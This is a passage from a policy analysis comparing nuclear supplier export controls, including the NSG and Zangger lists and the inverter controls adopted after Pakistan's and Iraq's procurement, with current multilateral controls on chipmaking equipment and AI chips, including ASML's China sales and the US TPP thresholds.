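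The last column leaves out extraterritorial controls. Most of these factories and machines contain American technology, so the US government can claim authority over many sales that other governments would otherwise license alone.

### Why one stage can be enough

A chip factory needs every kind of machine in the table. Even the best etching tools cannot make up for a lack of advanced lithography. In principle, then, a single government that controls the supply of one kind of machine can stop a buyer from making advanced chips, whatever other governments sell.

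By contrast, nuclear suppliers had to restrict both enrichment and reprocessing, because a bomb can be made from either enriched uranium or plutonium. A country that was refused a reprocessing plant could look for centrifuges instead, as Pakistan did.

Within one stage of the chip supply chain, however, suppliers can replace one another, so an export control works only if all of them join. According to CSIS, this worried American officials in 2022. Dutch and Japanese firms had not made some types of equipment because their American competitors were too strong and the research would have cost billions of dollars. Once Washington barred American companies from selling in China, a Dutch or Japanese firm could hope to have that market to itself, which might justify the research. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year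 or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States would then have lost sales and created new competitors for its own companies, while gaining almost nothing.

For this reason, the agreement that Washington reached with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023 covered more than the two countries' existing exports. According to CSIS's sources, both governments agreed to restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines. They also agreed not to replace the American equipment that U.S. controls had blocked, which meant keeping their companies out of markets those companies had not yet entered.

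### What the toolmakers earn in China

ASML sold €24.5 billion worth of machines in 2025 and earned another €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades, according to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* puts China's share of machine sales at 33 percent, down from 41 percent in 2024. That share is worth about €8.1 billion. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) instead gives 33 percent as China's share of all revenue, which would be €10.8 billion. Even on the lower figure, China was ASML's largest market.

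ASML expects China's share of its total sales to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. The drop in share overstates the drop in sales to China, because sales elsewhere are growing so fast. Caixin's *存储与AI芯片厂商需求强劲 光刻机巨头ASML再次拔高销售预期* (2026) notes that the amount ASML expects from China is higher than it planned at the start of the year, and that most of the demand is for making logic chips, which process data. With total sales now forecast at €44 billion to €45 billion, China would bring in around €9 billion. The forecast for China's share may prove too low. In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide about 25 percent of that year's revenue, but by Caixin Global's figures it provided 33 percent.

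The other toolmakers are at least as exposed to the Chinese market. An American congressional committee found that ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron together sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2025). ASML's revenue from China that year was a little over €10 billion, or about $11 billion, which leaves about $27 billion for the other four. In the financial years that ended in 2025, the three American firms each earned roughly 30 to 35 percent of their revenue in China, and Tokyo Electron about 40 percent.

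These figures are the most that a control could cost, and existing controls put much less at risk. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker, so none of its Chinese revenue comes from its most advanced product. Chinese factories mostly buy machines for making older kinds of chip, and governments have largely not restricted those machines. The sums at stake grow quickly when a government proposes to restrict them as well, or to stop companies from servicing machines already installed.

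The AI boom has made it easier for ASML to do without some Chinese orders. It sold a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and could not keep up with demand, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026). ASML (2026) told investors in July that it can build about 130 immersion machines this year and plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027. An immersion machine refused to a Chinese factory could probably go to one in Taiwan or South Korea instead. In an ordinary year it might stay unsold, and ASML's accounts describe demand outside China for its older machine types as weak in 2025. Governments negotiating a lasting agreement would have to consider such years too. ASML also spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, and a lasting loss of sales would leave it less to spend on staying ahead.

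South Korea is exposed in a different way because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that need a steady supply of new equipment and parts. When the American controls began in 2022, the United States gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year permits to keep buying for their Chinese plants. Any chip group that included South Korea would have to decide how to treat those factories.

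### How much China can make for itself

China's position differs greatly between ordinary chips and AI chips. A Just Security article forecasts that by 2027 China will overtake Taiwan as the largest producer of foundational chips, the simpler kinds used in cars and refrigerators. The article argues for tighter controls, but SMIC's growth also supports the forecast. A supplier group would already be too late to stop China from making these chips, although it could still slow expansion by withholding equipment.

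Advanced chips are harder to judge. SMIC was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips by 2022 (smaller numbers refer to newer manufacturing processes) and has since used multi-patterning to make more advanced ones. TSMC began earning revenue from its 2-nanometre process in the second quarter of 2026. SMIC also relies heavily on imported machines. Just Security describes Chinese firms stockpiling immersion machines before the Dutch rules caught up with the American ones. Those machines will last a long time, since about 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold over the past thirty years are still in use, according to its annual report. Export controls can stop new deliveries but do little about machines already in China, except by cutting off parts and service.

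The evidence on Chinese equipment is weakest for lithography, which matters most. Early in 2023 CSIS judged that the DUV machines of SMEE, the leading Chinese lithography company, were more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese ones in the chips they could make. SMEE's most advanced model was still a prototype. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that shares in equipment companies fell sharply on rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough in July 2026, and again more recently when CXMT announced new technology. Investors took the threat seriously, but their reaction is not evidence that a Chinese machine can run in a factory.

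Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that October that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked the drive to do so. Fouquet knows the technology better than almost anyone, but he was speaking to investors who wanted reassurance. Still, China's continued purchases support his claim, because a country with a good immersion machine of its own would not be spending billions of euros a year on ASML's.

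Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC have made more progress in etching and deposition, where a factory can replace imported machines one at a time. If they continue to improve, American and Japanese controls on those tools will become less effective before Dutch controls on lithography do. Blocking exports would then hinder chipmaking at fewer stages, and the Netherlands would matter more.

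### The two supplier bases compared

The NSG's seven founders included nearly every state able to build nuclear weapons from scratch, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017). Just Security proposes starting a chip group with the same six members that appear in the table of stages above: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

| | Nuclear suppliers, 1970s | Nuclear suppliers now | Chip and equipment suppliers, 2026 |
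|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 governments in 1975, 15 by 1977 | 48 NSG members, only some of which export whole plants | 6 main governments, besides China |
| Ownership | State bodies in the Soviet Union and France; private firms elsewhere, often with state backing | State-owned exporters in Russia and China; a mixture elsewhere | Mostly private companies with shares on a stock exchange |
| Sales at risk | A few enrichment and reprocessing plants; reactor sales could continue under safeguards | Mainly sales to the few states without full-scope safeguards | About a fifth of ASML's revenue in 2026 at most; around a third or more at other toolmakers in 2025 |
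| Speed of new entry | Decades, usually with a supplier's help | Decades for reactors; faster for dual-use parts | Decades for the hardest machines; a year or two if an established toolmaker backfills |

The chip group has only slightly fewer governments to coordinate than the NSG had in 1975. It would have far fewer than today's NSG, which has 48 members, but the NSG did not start with that many.

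The bigger difference is how much business suppliers lose by joining. A nuclear supplier could still sell reactors to almost any buyer that accepted inspections, so even France risked losing only particular contracts. Chip controls aimed at China offer no comparable terms that a buyer can accept to get the goods. Suppliers usually cannot sell their most advanced machines to China, one of the world's largest customers.

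China can also retaliate in ways that Pakistan never could against France. It can restrict rare earth exports, and regulations it issued in April 2026 let it forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign export rules it considers unjustified. ASML could then have to break one government's law to obey another's.

Ownership affects how governments feel these costs. When a private toolmaker loses Chinese orders, the loss appears in its quarterly results, and its managers and shareholders complain. One Dutch member of parliament called the American bill to impose common controls on allies "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). A government can instruct a state-owned exporter to forgo a sale, but it may be less willing to do so. State ownership did not make Russia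 and China more restrained as nuclear suppliers. They have used nuclear agreements with dozens of countries to win business for their state companies, while American, European and Japanese nuclear firms have had severe financial trouble. A reactor sale also brings decades of influence over the buyer's energy supply.

New suppliers also emerge differently in the two industries. Nuclear technology spread from one government to another over half a century, largely because suppliers chose to share it. Moscow began helping China with nuclear technology in 1955, and by 2004 China had sold two power reactors to Pakistan. In chipmaking equipment, ASML's latest advance in EUV light sources rests on 25 years of engineering, which a newcomer must match while ASML continues to improve. Existing toolmakers already have engineers, customers and related products, so if one firm stops selling, its quickest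 new competitor is likely to come from within the proposed group.

### Rivals inside one group, the target outside the other

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little in the 1970s, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had ended nuclear cooperation with China in 1961, alarmed by Mao Zedong's ambitions, but China still tested a bomb three years later. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* argues that this experience made Moscow receptive when India apparently misused American and Canadian supplies in the same way.

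Each superpower also worried about countries on its own side. The Soviet Union watched East Germany, Cuba and North Korea, while the United States watched West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. By one participant's account, the two superpowers had an understanding that "we would keep our politics out of the NSG". Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, nevertheless warned in 1977 that enlarging the group would show Moscow more of the West's dealings with its customers. But a stricter rule required each side to give up little that it wanted to keep, and a Soviet refusal to sell helped American security as much as an American one did.

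By the time China joined the NSG in 2004, the understanding had weakened. Russia had supplied India, and China later supplied Pakistan, in ways that most other members thought broke the rules. China has also opposed Indian membership, which some members and Indian diplomats attribute partly to its wider rivalry with India. Yet Russia and China both remain members, have formally accepted the guidelines and must at least argue that their sales comply. Neither gains from having more nuclear-armed neighbours. The group can therefore include most of the suppliers who might otherwise undercut it.

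The chip controls lack that common interest, and China could not sensibly join a group whose first task was to deny it equipment. If it stays out, it has strong reasons to buy from whichever member is least strict, to develop its own machines and eventually to sell them to other countries the group refuses to supply. The nuclear groups also left out the states they most worried about, such as India and Pakistan, but China is both a large customer and an important exporter, and those states were neither at the time.

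A chip group would lose very little by leaving out Russia, which makes no advanced chips or machines that anyone else needs. Russia can also do harm as a member. It belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member body that succeeded CoCom and keeps a general list of dual-use goods, and it has vetoed updates to that list since 2022, according to Just Security. Those vetoes explain much of the interest in a smaller group limited to states that make the relevant goods. A group with a different purpose, such as keeping AI chips from terrorists, might be able to include China, but it would not serve the purpose of the present controls.

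### Taiwan's place

Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips but is excluded from almost all the forums where governments discuss export controls. In 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, which regards Taiwan as part of its territory. Few states now recognise Taiwan diplomatically. The other five governments in the proposed chip group recognise Beijing and deal with Taipei through unofficial offices.

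Taiwan belongs to neither the NSG nor the Wassenaar Arrangement. Both admit new members by consensus, so China could block Taiwan from the NSG and Russia could block it from Wassenaar. China has kept India out of the NSG despite strong American lobbying, even though India is a recognised state with far more diplomatic weight than Taiwan.

Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after 1971, but the agency has continued to inspect its nuclear material under an arrangement involving the United States. This works because Taiwan is an importer of nuclear technology, so inspectors need access to its plants but nobody needs its vote on which items to control. In the chip trade, however, Taiwan is a principal supplier, and its officials would have to license exports, check where they went and share what they learned about buyers.

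So far Taiwan has aligned its export rules with those of the United States without a seat in a multilateral group. After October 2022, it announced that it would support enforcement of the American rule covering foreign goods made with American technology. Its trade agreement with the United States goes further. Just Security explains that Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to incorporate that rule into its own export regulations in return for better access to the American market. This secures Taiwanese cooperation at the most important stage of manufacture, but Taiwan applies rules that others have written. The Netherlands and Japan have no comparable agreement with Taiwan, so information about a suspicious buyer may have to pass through Washington.

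An informal supplier group might offer Taiwan more, because it needs no treaty, ratification or decision about whether a participant is a state. Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as Chinese Taipei, and a chip group could use similar wording. But China accepted those titles in bodies it belonged to. It would probably treat Taiwan's admission to a group directed against China as a serious provocation and retaliate against the European and Asian members. Those governments might prefer to let Taiwan attend technical meetings or follow the rules from outside, even though either choice would exclude the main chip manufacturer from decisions about what it may sell.

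### Whether a few suppliers are easier to organise

Sastry and colleagues have good reason to think that concentration helps. When only one company makes a machine, officials have one exporter to watch and do not have to persuade dozens of governments that a control is worthwhile. The early record also supports them. The United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan less than four months after announcing its own controls, whereas the nuclear suppliers took about seventeen years to agree on full-scope safeguards. All six governments in the proposed chip group are American partners, and most rely on the United States for their defence.

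That comparison makes the chip controls look somewhat better than they are. The 2023 understanding covered a few types of machine, left the details to be settled later, and had no common list or regular meetings to support it. The nuclear suppliers also settled their easier points quickly and then stalled on the harder ones, and chip controls have now reached that second stage.

Concentration also makes each supplier's cooperation harder to do without. If the Netherlands declines to restrict a type of immersion machine, Japanese restrictions cannot make up for it, because ASML supplies most of the market. The loss from restricting the machine would fall mainly on one company in one country, whereas a rule affecting many exporters would spread the loss. A majority of the group could not overrule the Dutch unless they had agreed in advance to be bound. The suppliers that France frustrated in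 1975 could still adopt stricter terms for their own large nuclear industries, but they have much less lithography equipment of their own to withhold.

A chip factory needs every kind of tool, so for now the other supplier countries can limit what a Chinese factory does with its lithography machines by refusing to sell it etching, deposition or inspection equipment. This works only while Chinese toolmakers cannot supply that equipment, and they are improving fastest in those areas. The small number of suppliers makes a chip group easier to assemble than the NSG was, but as the other countries lose this option, it also gives the Netherlands more power over the terms than France had in 1975.

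## How nuclear items are put on control lists

A supplier group's rules cover only the goods on its list. The nuclear suppliers expanded the NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" into a long list of pumps, tubes, valves and alloys. The list worked well for reactors and other complete plants, but poorly for the ordinary industrial goods that Pakistan and later Iraq set out to buy.

### From a treaty phrase to a trigger list

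The Zangger Committee followed the treaty's division between material and equipment. Memorandum A, on material, was the easier of the two because the IAEA's statute already defined source and special fissionable material, and the members could adopt that definition. They still had to decide which shipments were too small to control. The current text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), lets an exporter disregard annual shipments to any one country of less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium or 1,000 kilograms of thorium. For plutonium and enriched uranium, the limit is 50 "effective grams", a unit that counts highly enriched uranium more heavily than low-enriched.

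Memorandum B covers equipment and non-nuclear materials that some reactors need, such as heavy water and graphite. Its broad categories are reactors and the plants that reprocess spent fuel, make new fuel, enrich uranium or produce heavy water. Each category also includes equipment "especially designed or prepared" for it. Exporters would still have argued about which pumps and valves that covered, so the committee attached an annex describing individual items.

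The annex's entry for pumps, for example, covers those "especially designed or prepared for circulating the primary coolant", the fluid that carries heat away from a reactor's core. According to an explanatory note, such pumps may have elaborate seals to prevent leaks, and the definition includes pumps certified to Class 1 of the American engineering code for nuclear components. A licensing officer can check for this certification even without knowing what the designer intended.

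Whether an item is listed still depends on what its maker designed or adapted it to do, not on everything it could do. This leaves most ordinary trade uncontrolled. For instance, the list includes steam generators built for a reactor's main cooling circuit but not heat exchangers for its emergency cooling system. The weakness is that a component that performs identically to a listed one falls outside the list if its maker built it for another industry.

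The members had agreed on the memoranda in 1972, but they still had to persuade the Soviet Union. In February 1973, Soviet officials gave American diplomats their own list of items they thought should require safeguards. They also questioned some of the committee's entries and proposed additions, according to the archive summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023). The final memoranda are dated 14 August 1974, according to the committee's history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). Eight days later, the Soviet Union and seven other governments became the first to accept them in letters to the IAEA, which published the letters as *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974).

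Each government kept the right to interpret the list for itself and to control more than the list required, so two governments could still disagree about whether to control the same pump.

### What the Nuclear Suppliers Group added

The NSG reused the committee's work but needed its own document. Charles Van Doren, an American arms-control official quoted by Stewart, told the British that the committee's link to the NPT had made its approach unacceptable to France and some other exporters. He thought in retrospect that it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions without tying them to the treaty. The NSG's trigger list contained much the same items but was not tied to the treaty.

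The other change concerned know-how. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), technology directly associated with a listed item gets "as great a degree of scrutiny and control" as the item itself. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use the item. It includes blueprints, formulae and manuals, as well as training and consulting. The rule also covers software written for listed items, but not information already in the public domain or basic scientific research.

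This addressed the gap that Article III had left for technology, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". It is also harder to prevent an engineer from sharing knowledge than to stop a shipment at a port.

The NSG describes its trigger list as illustrative. The entries are examples of equipment that meets the "especially designed or prepared" test, and a government that wants to be strict can apply the same terms to other parts of a reactor or reprocessing plant. This flexibility also lets a government that wants to make a sale argue that an unlisted part was never meant to be covered.

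### How often the list changes

The dates in the table come from the Zangger Committee. The NSG's list closely follows the Committee's. The table leaves out a set of minor corrections in 2009.

| Date | Main change | Time since the last revision |
|---|---|---|
| September 1974 | First list published | |
| December 1978 | Heavy water plants; a few enrichment items | 4 years 3 months |
| February 1984 | Gas centrifuge parts | 5 years 2 months |
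| August 1985 | Reprocessing equipment | 1 year 6 months |
| February 1990 | Gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method | 4 years 6 months |
| May 1992 | More heavy water equipment | 2 years 3 months |
| April 1994 | Aerodynamic, chemical, laser, plasma and electromagnetic enrichment; coolant pumps | 1 year 11 months |
| May 1996 | Reactors, fuel fabrication, heavy water | 2 years 1 month |
| March 2000 | Uranium conversion | 3 years 10 months |
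| February 2008 | Valves for centrifuge plants | 7 years 11 months |
| June 2014 | Updated and consolidated text | 6 years 4 months |
| February 2017 | Neutron detectors; heavy water | 2 years 8 months |
| February 2020 | Graphite not meant for reactors taken off | 3 years |
| November 2025 | Heavy water controlled only for reactor use; three new production processes | 5 years 9 months |

Governments revised the list thirteen times in fifty-one years, or about once every four years. The largest revision, in 1994, replaced all of the annex's sections on reactors and isotope separation. Governments call these revisions "clarifications". In the 1994 letters, which the IAEA circulated, they wrote that new technology had "brought about the need to clarify" the list, and they repeated the phrase in the letters published by the IAEA (2000) when they added uranium conversion. The wording matters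 because the committee's mandate is only to interpret Article III.2, so it can add an item only if the treaty's phrase already covers it.

Members can also remove items from the list because of the same limit. In November 2025 they deleted infrared analysers from the section on heavy water plants, after concluding that the analysers used in these plants are not especially designed for that purpose.

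According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, every revision needs consensus and follows the same procedure as the original memoranda. For the centrifuge revision of 1984, governments sent separate letters over three weeks. The committee streamlined the process in 2007, and in 2025 its Danish chair sent one letter on behalf of all 39 members, which the IAEA published eight days later. But the paperwork was never the main delay, and the gaps between revisions have not noticeably shortened since 2007.

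The heavy water change shows how long even an uncontroversial amendment can take. The NSG's July 2023 list already limited the control to heavy water for use in reactors. The Zangger Committee, which has largely the same member governments, took at least another two years and four months to adopt matching wording.

The members made five revisions between 1990 and 2000 under the same consensus rule, so the rule only partly explains the delays. They worked faster when they had a reason to. Slow updates often do little harm, because a reactor vessel made today is recognisably the same kind of object as one made in 1974. The NSG also requires unanimous consent. In 2010 it decided to review both its lists in full, which took three years and produced 54 amendments. It then set up a standing group of technical experts to look for outdated parameters and missing items. Delays become dangerous when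 a buyer finds a way around the list and all the members have to agree on how to close the gap.

### Britain and the inverters

Pakistan found a way around the control list in the 1970s. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan supplied the country with centrifuge designs from Urenco in 1974 and returned home the next year to run the enrichment programme. Through contacts among Urenco's European suppliers, the programme bought parts, many of them ordinary industrial goods, instead of trying to import complete centrifuges, which the list would have covered.

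One of those goods was the inverter, also called a frequency changer. It changes the frequency of electricity from the public supply to set the speed of a motor. Lifts and many other machines use inverters, but a centrifuge needs one with an unusually high output frequency.

British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, and inferred that it was building centrifuges. Yet the trigger list did not cover inverters. One official described such "grey area" goods as having "respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field". Treating every sale as suspect would hurt British exporters, but if Britain accepted any plausible explanation from the buyer, some of the goods would end up in an enrichment plant.

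Britain decided in October 1978 to put inverters under national export control, and the Department of Trade reluctantly agreed. One of its officials doubted that the measure would work and worried about its effect on other trade, but saw no other practicable way to stop the sale to Pakistan. He assumed that Britain would refuse future licences only for inverters that could be, and probably would be, used with centrifuges. He also thought it essential to persuade other countries to follow, since Pakistan could otherwise buy inverters elsewhere.

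With the NSG no longer meeting, Britain had to ask them separately. Stewart describes how officials sorted the possible suppliers:

- They believed that the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland made suitable inverters.
- They thought that Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy could make them, but were not sure that they did.
- They did not approach a further set of potential makers, which included the Soviet Union, China, India, Israel, South Korea, Brazil and Pakistan itself.

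Nine of the eleven governments in the first two groups belonged to the NSG, so a single meeting could have reached nearly all of them. Instead, Britain asked each government separately whether it controlled inverters and whether it would stop sales to Pakistan. Some agreed to controls over the following years, but coverage varied widely by country. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, the year Britain began asking.

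Britain raised the issue of centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee in 1981, partly because of the committee's wider membership and apparently also to push Switzerland to deal with enrichment exports. The resulting centrifuge revision of February 1984 put inverters on the trigger list for the first time. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding Export of Nuclear Material* (1984) contains letters from fifteen governments, not including Switzerland.

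The new entry did not really solve the problem, because it covered only inverters "especially designed or prepared" to drive centrifuge motors. The committee's mandate allowed nothing broader. A manufacturer could still sell a fast, stable inverter built for another industry without a nuclear licence. Britain had spent about eight years getting inverters onto the list, but the list still did not cover the ordinary industrial inverters that had started the affair.

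### Iraq and the dual-use list of 1992

Iraq took the same approach further, buying dual-use goods that the NSG did not control and using them to make trigger-list items at home. The NSG's paper in the IAEA circular describes this without naming Iraq. Adding detail to the trigger list could not have stopped Iraq, because a country that can import a sufficiently accurate machine tool does not need to import the centrifuge part.

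Iraq was also a party to the NPT, so it was harder to dismiss the problem as one confined to countries outside the treaty. Suppliers had known about the problem in Iraq for years, and Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that wrote the dual-use rules, objected to accounts in which they discovered it suddenly. But he gave the Gulf War much of the credit for the support that made early agreement possible. Meanwhile, CoCom was dropping some nuclear-related goods from its own list, so existing controls were about to weaken.

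The NSG set up the working group after its meeting in The Hague in March 1991. The group met four times in nine months, reached consensus by February 1992 and had a complete list ready for members to adopt in Warsaw that April, thirteen months after the Hague meeting. Decisions still required consensus, and members had many competing interests. Governments had companies to protect, and Britain's defence ministry worried that the rules might hamper purchases for its own nuclear weapons. But after Iraq, no member wanted to be the one holding up the agreement.

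The dual-use list covers goods for making the bomb itself, such as detonators, as well as goods for producing its material. Unlike the trigger list, it is meant to be definitive. The NSG says the list should cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". Its paper defines neither word, but an item is presumably significant if it could make what the guidelines call "a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear activities outside safeguards. Controllable seems to mean that officials can describe the item precisely enough to license it without disrupting a large volume of ordinary trade.

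The exclusions support that reading. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover beryllium, for example, but not the beryllium windows in X-ray machines or emeralds, which contain beryllium. They cover very accurate machine tools, except those that can make only gears or crankshafts. They also cover robots that can handle high explosives, but not robots that paint cars. Someone evidently considered each of these trades and decided not to restrict it.

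### Reading one entry

Inverters finally got an entry that did not depend on what the maker had in mind. Entry 3.A.1 covers any frequency changer that can drive a motor and has all of these characteristics:

1. It delivers at least 40 volt-amperes of power, in more than one phase.
2. It operates at 600 hertz (cycles per second) or more.
3. It holds its frequency to better than 0.2 percent.

The power limit excludes only very small devices. The frequency limit excludes many more, because centrifuge motors need an unusually high frequency. The wall of a spinning rotor moves at a speed of v = π × d × f, where d is the rotor's diameter and f is the number of turns per second. The trigger list gives the wall speed of a centrifuge as around 300 metres per second or more. To reach 300 metres per second, a rotor 15 centimetres across must turn about 640 times a second. The simplest kind of motor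 makes one turn for each cycle of the current, so it needs a supply of about 640 hertz. The public supply runs at 50 or 60 hertz, and an inverter for a lift does not need to go anywhere near 640.

The limit is imperfect. By the same formula, a rotor 40 centimetres across reaches 300 metres per second at only about 240 turns a second. Some legitimate high-speed machinery also needs more than 600 hertz, and its makers now have to apply for licences. The aim was to leave the licensing office with few enough sales to examine each one properly.

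The trigger list still has its own entry for inverters made for centrifuges, so the two lists now work together:

| | Zangger trigger list, 1984 | NSG trigger list, 2023 | NSG dual-use list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be made for centrifuges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output frequency | 600 to 2,000 hertz | 600 hertz or more | 600 hertz or more |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.1% | Better than 0.2% | Better than 0.2% |
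| Other limits | Distortion below 2%; efficiency above 80% | None | Power of at least 40 volt-amperes |

Each change since 1984 has widened the control. Under the old wording, a supplier could have claimed that an inverter was exempt because its efficiency was poor or its frequency was slightly above 2,000 hertz.

The notes to entry 3.A.1 deal with other ways around it. Companies sell these devices under many names, including variable speed drives and AC power supplies, so the notes list them. An inverter built into a larger machine counts if it is a principal part of the purchase, could be removed, and would then meet the limits. A newer difficulty is that manufacturers can use software to hold a capable inverter below 600 hertz. Under the notes, governments should take such restrictions into account when deciding whether the entry applies. The NSG also controls the software and codes that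 would remove the restriction, since otherwise a buyer could import the restricted version and unlock it later.

### Goods on no list

Precise thresholds show buyers which items are not controlled. An inverter that stops at 590 hertz is outside entry 3.A.1, even if the exporter's government is sure that it is going to a weapons programme. In 2004, at a meeting in Gothenburg, the NSG added a catch-all control for such cases, under which members should have laws that require a licence for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity".

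With a catch-all power like this in 1978, Britain could have stopped one suspicious consignment without controlling all inverters. That would have resolved most of the Department of Trade's worries about other exports. It would have done less to stop sales by foreign manufacturers, because a catch-all works only if someone knows or suspects where the goods are going, and other governments might not have had Britain's information. The NSG encourages members to tell one another when they refuse a sale on these grounds, but does not require them to.

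The catch-all is also narrower than the rules for listed goods. Under the NSG's dual-use rules, suppliers should refuse listed goods for nuclear explosives and for enrichment or reprocessing outside safeguards, but the catch-all refers only to explosives. Suppose a buyer wants an unlisted inverter for a secret centrifuge plant. A strict government would probably treat the plant as part of a bomb programme and stop the sale. Another could accept the buyer's claim that the plant was for reactor fuel and decide that the inverter needed no licence.

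## How chips and chipmaking tools are put on control lists

The NSG eventually defined inverters by what they can do, because officials could rarely prove what a maker intended them for. Chip controls also rely almost entirely on technical measurements. An AI chip needs an American export licence if its speed exceeds a set threshold, and a lithography machine needs one if its precision does.

### Scoring a chip

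AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the American control list, which appears in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau is part of the Commerce Department and writes the rules for dual-use exports. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

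MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, a step that makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. The industry counts this step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Many AI chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the score is often the same for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Exporters must use the combined theoretical maximum speed of all the chip's processing units. They leave out the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

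The other measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with non-planar transistors, the upright kind found in advanced chips, counts toward this area. The density measure catches small chips that are fast for their size, which a buyer could combine to do the work of a large one.

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
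|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Part c covers high-bandwidth memory sold without a processor if it can move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, an exemption that covers many gaming graphics cards. In August 2026, American regulations still referred to the same notes for calculating TPP, according to CustomsMobile, a website that tracks the regulations.

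In January 2025 the Bureau extended the licence requirement for part a to the whole world, but that May it announced it would not enforce the new requirements. Exporters were then unsure which requirements still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, needs a licence even for its operations elsewhere.

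### Nvidia's H200, step by step

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre company, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The published speed already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of it, or 494.75.
2. TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.
3. That is more than three times 4,800, so the H200 falls under part a whatever its density.

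The H200 would almost certainly meet the density test too. A chip with a score of 15,832 has a density below 5.92 only if its silicon covers more than about 2,670 square millimetres, roughly three times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. The H200 also contains high-bandwidth memory, but part c excludes memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

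The score determines only whether an exporter needs a licence. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory, and it often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The H200 is below both limits, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The policy covers only exports from the United States and sets many conditions.

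Officials appear to have chosen the chips first and then set the new limits to fit them. AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau names as another example, scores about 20,900 on AMD's published figures, just inside the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and remains subject to the presumption of denial.

### How the line has moved since 2022

| Date | Main change to the American chip rules |
|---|---|
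| October 2022 | First control: a score of 4,800 together with chip-to-chip links of 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Link speed dropped; performance density and lower thresholds added |
| April 2024 | Corrections and clarifications |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory added |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licence requirement, later not enforced; a separate rule on chip factories |
| February 2025 | Correction on licence requirements |
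| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China below 21,000 and 6,500 gigabytes a second |

Nvidia designed chips to stay within the limits set by the first two versions of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it had both high processing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. For China, Nvidia sold the A800, which had the same processing speed but links of only 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, designed the same way. The Bureau concluded that some chips outside its rule could train AI models almost as well as the ones it controlled.

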